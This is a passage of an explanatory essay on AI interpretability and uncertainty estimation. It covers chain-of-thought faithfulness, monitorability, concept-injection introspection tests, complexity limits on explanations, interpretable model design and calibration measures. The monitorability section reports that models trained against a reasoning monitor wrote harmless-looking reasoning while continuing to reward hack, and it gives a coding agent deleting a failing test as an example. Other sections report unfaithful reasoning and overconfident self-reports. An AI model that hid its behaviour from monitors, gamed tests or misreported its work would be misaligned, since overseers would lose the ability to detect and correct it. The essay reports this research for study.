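Claude's 0.04% is compatible with its poor result in Anthropic's study because the hint experiment there counts only cases where a hidden influence has already changed the answer, while this one counts all pairs and detects only a bias strong enough to produce repeated contradictions. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because the team estimates that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. Removing ambiguous questions from earlier versions had already lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

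A contradiction doesn't prove that the model chose "no" before it produced its reasons, because different wording may lead it to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

The team found another problem in hard mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, had to find every *n* for which positive whole numbers satisfy

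$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

The model tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then concluded, correctly, that only *n* = 1 works, but the "careful examination of the constraints" it claimed to have done does not appear in the text. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same three developers.

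### Larger models and harder tasks

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the problems got easier. A likely reason is that a model that can already solve a problem doesn't need to write out the steps.

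But a model can rely little on its written reasoning without that reasoning being unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when the model already had a strong belief about it, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the end of their reasoning but were more sensitive to its earlier steps.

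Newer evidence shows no simple trend with size. In Young's experiment, the number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. With only 12 models, he could easily have missed a modest effect. The evidence on difficulty is somewhat better, because on a hard enough problem the model may have to use the text as working memory. Even then, the text may leave out an influence such as the professor's opinion.

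### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning text can be useful to a safety team without being a full account of the computation. If a coding agent writes that it will get past a failing test by deleting it, a person or another model monitoring the text can stop the agent without knowing how it came up with the idea. Monitorability is the degree to which reasoning text lets an overseer detect this kind of behaviour. Accurate text can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the fact the overseer needs.

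Monitors may see much more than users do. A keyword search of Young's results found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The search was crude, since a mention doesn't prove that the model admitted relying on the hint. But a user who sees only the final answer would usually not know there was a hint.

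Training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can hide bad behaviour without stopping it. Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning text can reveal reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. When they made a monitor's verdict on this reasoning part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept exploiting the flaws.

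In 2026, monitorability is useful but not secure. OpenAI has said that monitorability decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. But Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2026 training method that used pairs of reversed questions, much like their own, and improved monitoring accuracy by 35 percentage points. They recommend using reasoning text to reject doubtful outputs rather than to certify good ones, because an obvious flaw is informative, but text without one may still have left something out.

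Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### Asking models about planted thoughts

To test whether a self-report reflects anything inside the model, researchers need to know what is there at the time. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted a known concept. He recorded a Claude model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a direction representing bread, a steering vector like the one in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He added it at various strengths to the activations at one layer while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

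A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported the injection before naming the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model pushed strongly towards the word "bread" might output the word first and then infer from its own output that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable.

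Failures were more common than successes. One model given the injected concept "ocean" replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Even successful replies often included vivid details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify.

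Another of his experiments bears directly on Sarkar's premise. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called it an accident. If he also added the bread direction to the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the reply as intended. Its account of its own behaviour therefore depended on earlier internal states as well as on the visible text, which means it had some access to those states, at least in this artificial setting.

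*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open-weight models. The table shows its results for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Version of the model | Detects an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Standard chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat version with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model claimed to detect injections about equally often whether or not there was one. Its 40% detection rate is therefore not evidence that it could detect them. In OLMo, another open model, training to imitate good replies was not enough to produce this ability, which appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

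The last row suggests that the chat version detects more than it reports. The researchers suspected that training the model to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals. Detection rose sharply, but the model both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. A model's "no" therefore doesn't give an auditor good evidence that nothing is there.

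Noticing a foreign pattern is also a much simpler task than giving the reasons for an answer about two drugs. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) nevertheless see promise in learning about a model by talking to it. The model adapts its explanations to what the user already understands. They admit that this approach may miss important behaviour and is poorly suited to deceptive models. As a remedy, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers change parts of the model during the conversation and check whether its explanations fit the changes.

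## Proofs about short explanations and models built to be interpretable

Feature scores, circuits and models' explanations of themselves are all far shorter than the models they describe. The AI Frontiers essay argued that such short explanations must leave out rare cases, and two recent papers try to formalize this intuition. Unlike the impossibility results for feature attribution, their proofs apply to more than one family of methods. If the proofs hold, engineers have a reason to train readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

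A language model's code and weights are a completely faithful description of it, but nobody can read them. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a person reading English nonfiction day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A small model with 7 billion parameters, at only 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or about seven years of reading. Memorising it is even less realistic, since the world record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, which is at most 233,000 bits.

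### The shortest program

A description's size alone doesn't show how much shorter it could be. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code can print it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string or a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

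For a model *f*, the complexity *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model on every input. The size of the model's code and weights is an upper limit. The true value could be much lower, for instance if a huge network had learned only to multiply. No general procedure can compute *K*(*f*), so nobody knows the complexity of any real chatbot.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to compare explanations with models. An explanation, in this theory, is a second and simpler function *g* that takes the same inputs as the model and tries to give the same outputs. The central result is the complexity gap theorem:

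$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

The constant *c* depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose that *g* matched the model on every input. Then *f* and *g* would be the same function, and the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. So *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

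The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a drug checker follows a simple rule for a million pairs of drugs, with one exception. An exact description must identify the exception, which takes about 20 bits. Someone who states only the rule saves those 20 bits and is wrong about one pair in a million. The theorem doesn't distinguish this excellent explanation from one that is wrong half the time.

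### Counting the short explanations

A counting argument shows when short explanations have to fail badly. There is one empty program, two programs of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so the number of programs with at most *k* bits is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} 2^i = 2^{k+1} - 1$$

At most 2<sup>101</sup> − 1 functions can therefore have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer. There are 2<sup>1024</sup> functions that take ten yes-or-no inputs and answer yes or no, because the inputs have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations and a function can give either answer to each. Fewer than one in 10<sup>277</sup> of these functions has a description that short.

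Most of them don't even have a good approximation that short. Pick one of these functions at random and compare it with one fixed explanation. The chance that the two agree on at least three quarters of the 1,024 combinations is at most e<sup>−128</sup>, by a standard inequality that Rao applies. Multiplying by the number of available explanations gives

$$2^{101} \times e^{-128} < 10^{-25}$$

It is therefore practically certain that every explanation of 100 bits or fewer gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

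Rao's much stronger version, in which this holds for nearly any explanation shorter than the full table of answers, can't be right. An explanation could store 60% of the table and, for the rest, always give whichever of the two answers is more common there. It would be wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, which is an error of at most 20%.

More importantly, trained models are not random functions. A random function's answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to the next. A model that does well on new questions must have found regularities in its training data, and a short description can use those regularities. Rao suggests that complex systems may still behave like random functions in some regions of their input. That is possible, but counting can't show how large those regions are, so researchers have to measure what a short explanation leaves out of a particular model.

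The number of inputs also matters. Rao's simple recipe for describing a function whose output changes gradually is to cut the input space into small cells and list one output for each. With ten slices per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 20 inputs need 10<sup>20</sup>. These counts are only upper limits, because a cleverer description may be much shorter. The paper also claims a lower limit for every gradual function, but a function that always outputs the same number is a counterexample.

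Real data can make the task easier. If a model takes 1,000 measurements but they effectively vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent in the number of cells is 10 instead of 1,000.

### Why local explanations can be simple

A local explanation has to match the model only near one input, so it can often be far simpler than a global one. At the same complexity, it can always be at least as accurate near that input, since the global explanation could also be used there.

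Suppose a risk model's output changes by at most 0.01 for each extra milligram of a drug, and the patient's current risk is 0.30. Within 5 milligrams of her dose, the output must stay between 0.25 and 0.35. "About 0.30 at doses close to yours" is then accurate to within 0.05, however complicated the model is elsewhere. More generally, if the output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then at any input *x* within a distance *r* of the original input *x*<sub>0</sub>,

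$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le L\,r$$

One number is enough to explain the whole neighbourhood if *Lr* is no larger than the error the user will accept.

Rao claims that explanations can stay almost this short in larger neighbourhoods. The proof splits the neighbourhood into small regions and uses a program that returns the right value for each, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values. Local explanations are therefore reliably short only when the neighbourhood is small or the model is simple there.

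Text has no natural equivalent of a slightly higher dose, because even a one-word change, such as adding "not", can reverse an answer. A local explanation of a chatbot can instead cover a chosen set of variations, such as the four versions of the patient's question that name both drugs, only one or the other, or neither. "It warns only when the question names both" might be exactly true of those four versions, but it wouldn't cover how the chatbot handles her other prescriptions.

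### A trilemma for regulators

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. Rao assumes that people can only understand explanations up to some level of complexity. If developers may build models of any complexity, some models will exceed that level, and by the gap theorem every understandable explanation of such a model is wrong somewhere.

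The proof's weak step is from "wrong somewhere" to "not negligible". It uses worst-case error, the largest error on any single input. For a model that answers yes or no, one mistake in a billion cases counts as the maximum possible error. For a model that outputs a probability, the proof guarantees an error only as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is close to zero. The guaranteed error doesn't grow with the model's complexity in either case, contrary to the proof's claim. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a regulator's demand for an understandable explanation that is right in 99.9% of cases.

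The policy advice is sounder than the theorem. Rao wants rules to specify how simple an explanation must be, how much error it may contain and what purpose it serves, with stricter limits on error for riskier uses. A rule requiring "full explainability" with no error would force developers to supply a description as complex as the model itself.

### Adding performance to the equation

Suzuki and Wang also account for how well the model performs. Their inequality relates three quantities, all measured in bits, for a prompt *x* and the output *y* that the model should give.

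Log perplexity measures performance. If the model gives the right output a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) of 1/1,024, the log perplexity is 10 bits, and better models score lower. The next quantity is the length of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt, *e<sub>x</sub>*. To qualify, the explanation must allow a program to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Finally, *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the prompt. Averaged over the prompts and right outputs that the system meets in use, they satisfy

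$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|e_X|\,\bigr] + \text{small terms} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof works by compressing the right output. Anyone who has the prompt and a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output. A standard coding method can then identify the right one with about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) more bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the right reply has a complexity of 500 bits and the model gives it a probability of 1/1,024, the code takes about 10 bits, so the explanation needs roughly 490 bits or more.

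Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma because a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand and complete faithfulness cannot all exist together. Chatbots have to work in a complex environment and users want good answers they can understand, so Suzuki and Wang would give up complete faithfulness. They think AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

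This conclusion is much stronger than the inequality supports. A program can always produce an output by storing it and printing it, so an output's complexity can't be much greater than its own length:

$$C(y \mid x) \le |y| + \text{constant}$$

The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than one output. Suppose the right answer to the patient's question is 200 words long. Leaving the constants aside, the inequality might rule out a completely faithful explanation of 50 words, but not one of 250 words, which she could read in about a minute. In practice, an explanation that reproduced all the model's probabilities for her prompt would probably be far longer than that, but the inequality doesn't prove it.

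It might prove more about long outputs. An uncompressed million-pixel image takes about 24 million bits. But a model can't predict much of the fine detail in an image, so its log perplexity would also be large and would cancel part of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang say that the two don't cancel in general.

They also point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as an explanation of its behaviour on any one prompt. This is true, but the resulting limit is still no greater than the length of a single output. Treating a million answers as one long output might give a stronger result, because a single explanation would then have to account for all of them.

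The inequality doesn't apply to partial explanations, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. For example, a patient who asks whether an advertisement changed a chatbot's recommendation doesn't need the probability of every reply it could have written, and there may well be a short, true answer to her question.

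### Training models to be readable

Rao suggests that engineers should put more effort into designing models that are easier to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Anticipating the gap theorem, she argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler one has to be wrong in places. She wanted people to use interpretable models from the outset, and argued that these often predict just as well when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. A chatbot has to handle open-ended text, and no comparably simple model does that nearly as well.

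Weight-sparse transformers are language models meant to be easier to trace. Training forces most of their weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and an analyst has fewer paths to follow. The simplified models that Gao's team at OpenAI trained were of this type, but they were small research models that could not compete with commercial chatbots.

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, leaves most of the network dense but gives some of its internal variables a meaning in advance. Its August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the approach. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 tests of saliency maps. The company's largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Chinchilla. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens in a text instead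 of only predicting the next one.

Training such a model requires text with labelled concepts, and no suitable collection existed. Guide Labs' software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as politics to stylistic traits such as sarcasm. The company then trained an annotator to mark which concepts appear in each chunk of text, and ran it on more than a trillion tokens.

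The concepts enter the model just before its last step. A layer at that point splits the activations into concepts, so that the score of each possible next token *y* is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here φ<sub>*c*</sub>(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ(*y*) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "dangerous" gets 2.1 from a concept for drug safety, 0.9 from one for blood pressure and 0.4 from the remainder, for a total score of 3.4. If an engineer removes the drug-safety concept, the score falls to exactly 1.3. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's feature, the concept is part of the model's calculation by design. The engineer can strengthen or suppress it without retraining the model.

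The model can also retrieve training texts that it represents similarly to its output. Guide Labs says this similarity doesn't show that those texts caused the output.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The variable's contribution would be numerically correct, but a person who read the label would misunderstand it.

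The sum also covers only the end of the computation. The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the rest of the network largely determines how active each concept is. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim people can understand the whole model. If such a model missed the interaction between verapamil and Paxlovid, an engineer might learn that the drug-safety concept was barely active, but wouldn't know why.

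### A small and fixed cost

The paper's most important claim is that this kind of interpretability carries only a small penalty, which doesn't grow as models get larger. To test this, Guide Labs trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models at different scales, with and without the concept layer. The largest runs used about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. The company reports that, for each type of model, the concept layer added a small offset that stayed fixed across this range.

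Comparing models with and without the concept layer is a good way to isolate its effect on performance. Comparing Steerling-8B with other developers' models is less informative. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing. But those models differed in more than interpretability, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the performance lost to the concept layer.

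A slowly growing gap in performance can be hard to detect even over a thousandfold range of computing. Suppose the prediction error of ordinary models is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.050</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing, and the error of interpretable models is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.049</sup>. A thousandfold increase in computing would raise the ratio of the interpretable models' error to the ordinary models' error by only 0.7%, which is easy to mistake for no change.

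The paper describes the offset as a shift in "compute-optimal scaling exponents". These exponents normally describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and they can shift without making the model worse. But a fixed shift in the exponent for prediction error would be a disadvantage that grows with scale.

Guide Labs also used the smaller models to predict how well Steerling-8B would do, and came within 0.11 nats of its actual prediction error, which is an error of up to about 12% in perplexity. The forecast is reasonable, but too rough to rule out a modest extra performance penalty in models many times larger.

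The company measured interpretability in four ways:

- how accurately the model predicts which labelled concepts are present
- how cleanly it separates labelled concepts from everything else it represents
- how much of each prediction comes from concepts instead of the remainder
- how closely its internal concepts match their human-readable labels

All four measures improved with more computing in both types of model. Some improvement on the first is expected, since recognising a text's topic is a language task and larger models are better at most language tasks. The improvement on the third is more interesting, because a larger model could have learned to bypass the concepts and apparently did the opposite.

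None of the four measures shows whether the explanations help users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. All of these results come from the company that built the models, so the claim of a fixed penalty would be much more convincing if an independent group repeated the comparison, preferably with models closer in size to the chatbots people use.

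## Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong

A patient who reads "these drugs do not interact" in a chatbot's answer may care more about how often such answers are wrong than about how the chatbot produced this one. An estimate of that risk doesn't have to describe the model's computation, and researchers can check it by counting errors.

An answer can be wrong because the question is vague or because the model lacks information. If a user asks whether Paxlovid is safe "with my blood pressure pill", the right answer depends on which pill she takes. Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. If she names a pill that came out last month, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the model may not have been trained on any text about it. She can't tell from "60% sure" which kind applies, so a chatbot should ask which pill she means in the first case, and look up the drug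 or send her to a pharmacist in the second.

Agents work through a task in many steps and use tools such as search engines, which adds another source of uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that these tools can return bad results, and that examining the model cannot show how often they do.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into *M* bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

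$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the total number of answers and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.70 - 0.90| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.55 - 0.60| = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125$$

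so its confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers given with 90% confidence were right, and 70 of the 100 given with 60% confidence. Putting each group in its own bin would give an ECE of 0.10, but putting all the answers in one bin would give zero, because average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 75%.

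Confidence can also have a low ECE without being useful, as with the system that gave every drug pair a 10% risk. In the first example, 125 of the 200 answers were right, so a chatbot that attached "62.5%" to all of them would have an ECE of zero. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The chatbot that said 90% and 60% scores 0.58, which is poor but better than the 0.5 scored by the chatbot that always said 62.5%, even though that one is perfectly calibrated.

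In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex how likely its own software fixes were to work. The ECE was 0.42. They reduced it to 0.01 with Platt scaling, which passes the stated figures through a smooth curve fitted to known outcomes. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order. An engineer with the corrected figures would know that about a third of the fixes work, but would have little idea which ones.

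### Token probabilities and stated confidence

On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. An open answer is harder because multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer and leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. A method called P(True) avoids both problems by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "true".

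Companies often don't release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a chatbot to rate its confidence in an answer with a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident". The reply is generated text, like a model's explanation of itself, so it may not be accurate.

Post-training tends to make all of these estimates worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used exam questions from 57 subjects to compare six open models before and after post-training. The table shows four of them, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer letters.

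| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

One likely cause is how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty.

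The chat format also worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. When the answer was presented as their own, models gave it a percentage 18 points higher on average and expressed their confidence in much stronger words. A developer can use this by quietly presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a percentage, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.18 on average. *BaseCal* (2026) instead corrects the chat model's confidence with signals from the model as it was before post-training.

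The stated percentages were very bad in absolute terms, with expected calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.71 for the chat versions. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately, three of which are always wrong, so a model that was completely certain each option was correct would score 0.75. These figures therefore can't be compared with those from tests that ask only about the answer a model chose.

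*ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, is a test of that simpler kind. It tests 15 commercial models on 200 four-option questions, which include sums, spatial puzzles, the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The main measure is the Brier score, which is calculated without bins. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

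Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking options at random and saying "25%" every time.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and knowledge, so this is less damning than it sounds. The chatbot that says "62.5%" about everything, and is right 62.5% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.234. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was badly miscalibrated.

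### Asking the same question ten times

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated runs can produce different answers. Semantic entropy uses this variation as a sign of uncertainty. Software collects several answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each one implies the other. It then calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups.

Suppose the patient's question goes to the chatbot ten times. Seven answers say in various words that the drugs don't interact, two say that her blood pressure may fall too far, and one says that Paxlovid will stop working. With *p<sub>g</sub>* as the share of answers in group *g*, the entropy is

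$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if they all disagreed. Counting meanings instead of wordings matters because seven differently phrased versions of "no interaction" would otherwise look like disagreement.

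The entropy of 0.80 is a warning sign, but it isn't the probability that the answer is wrong. To turn it into a figure such as "wrong about 40% of the time", an engineer needs past answers with a similar entropy and a record of which were right. The answers may also vary because the question was vague, and the entropy doesn't distinguish this from a lack of knowledge.

Developers who can read the model's activations can train a probe for correctness, a small network that takes the activations at the end of an answer and learns from labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. This option takes less computation because it needs only one answer per question. The probe is the same kind of tool as the detectors for harmful prompts, but trained on different labels.

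### The same mistake every time

In the example, seven of ten answers repeated the same falsehood. If all ten had repeated it, the entropy would have been zero and the patient would have seen no warning.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent errors" for wrong answers that a model repeats when sampled again. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing.

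That collapse follows almost directly from the definition, because there is no entropy to detect when every sample agrees on the same error. It is more informative that methods without this limitation also got worse. P(True) fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and a probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Probes did worse still when trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse. So consistent errors seem to leave less trace even in the model's activations.

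Larger models may not fix this. Across Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. As models improve, then, repeated sampling can catch a smaller share of their remaining errors. These models all date from 2024, so the trend needs checking on newer ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in the training data partly explain the consistent errors, but they haven't tested this.

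A second model can help detect errors because it often makes different ones. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Adding a probe that read another model's activations for the same answer raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

Asking several chatbots whether they agree is riskier. Kaddour and colleagues had three leading models predict, before writing any code, whether they would complete each programming task. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

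### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers instead of a confidence figure, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

Suppose the chatbot must classify each drug pair as having no interaction, or a minor, moderate or serious one. Engineers first collect *n* calibration cases for which they know the right class. For each case they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right class, so a high score means that the truth surprised the model. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take as their threshold the score in position

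$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question *x*, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than this threshold, *q*:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the chatbot lists every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the patient's pair, the model might give 0.55 to no interaction, 0.05 to minor, 0.22 to moderate and 0.18 to serious. The chatbot would then answer "none, moderate or serious". She should certainly consult a pharmacist after that answer, even though "none" had by far the highest probability.

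The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and it is an average over all the calibration sets and new questions that might turn up. It isn't a promise about this patient. If nine in ten questions concern common drugs and the sets are right for 94% of those, they can be right for only 54% of questions about rare drugs and still reach 90% overall. A weak model can also meet the guarantee by listing nearly every class every time.

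The proof assumes that new cases could be shuffled in with the calibration cases without anyone being able to tell. Pharmacists' tidy test questions and patients' messages probably don't meet this condition, and neither do questions from before and after a change of model. Open-ended answers are a further problem because they have no fixed list of classes. Engineers can build the set from sampled answers, but if the model never produces the right answer, no threshold will put it in the set.

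### Hard questions and long answers

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on ConfidenceBench, but both had large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI's results from February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, give Gemini an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50%, and Claude 34% and 46%. The models' confidence apparently falls far too little as the questions get harder. Mistakes in the test may account for some of the calibration error, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gave the correct answer to one of those questions would count as overconfident.

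Proof exercises gave better results. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its error was only 0.008, so a user could have relied on that level from GPT-5.2, but not from most other models.

Open problems in mathematics are harder than exam questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate the probability for each. The researchers removed five problems that were badly stated and eight that already had solutions, including two whose solutions the model found while preparing the list. The model's probabilities implied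 that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine.

Part of this gap comes from how the problems were chosen. The model picked problems where it rated its chances highly, which favors those where its rating was too high. It might be less overconfident on problems picked by somebody else. The ratings did help to rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems.

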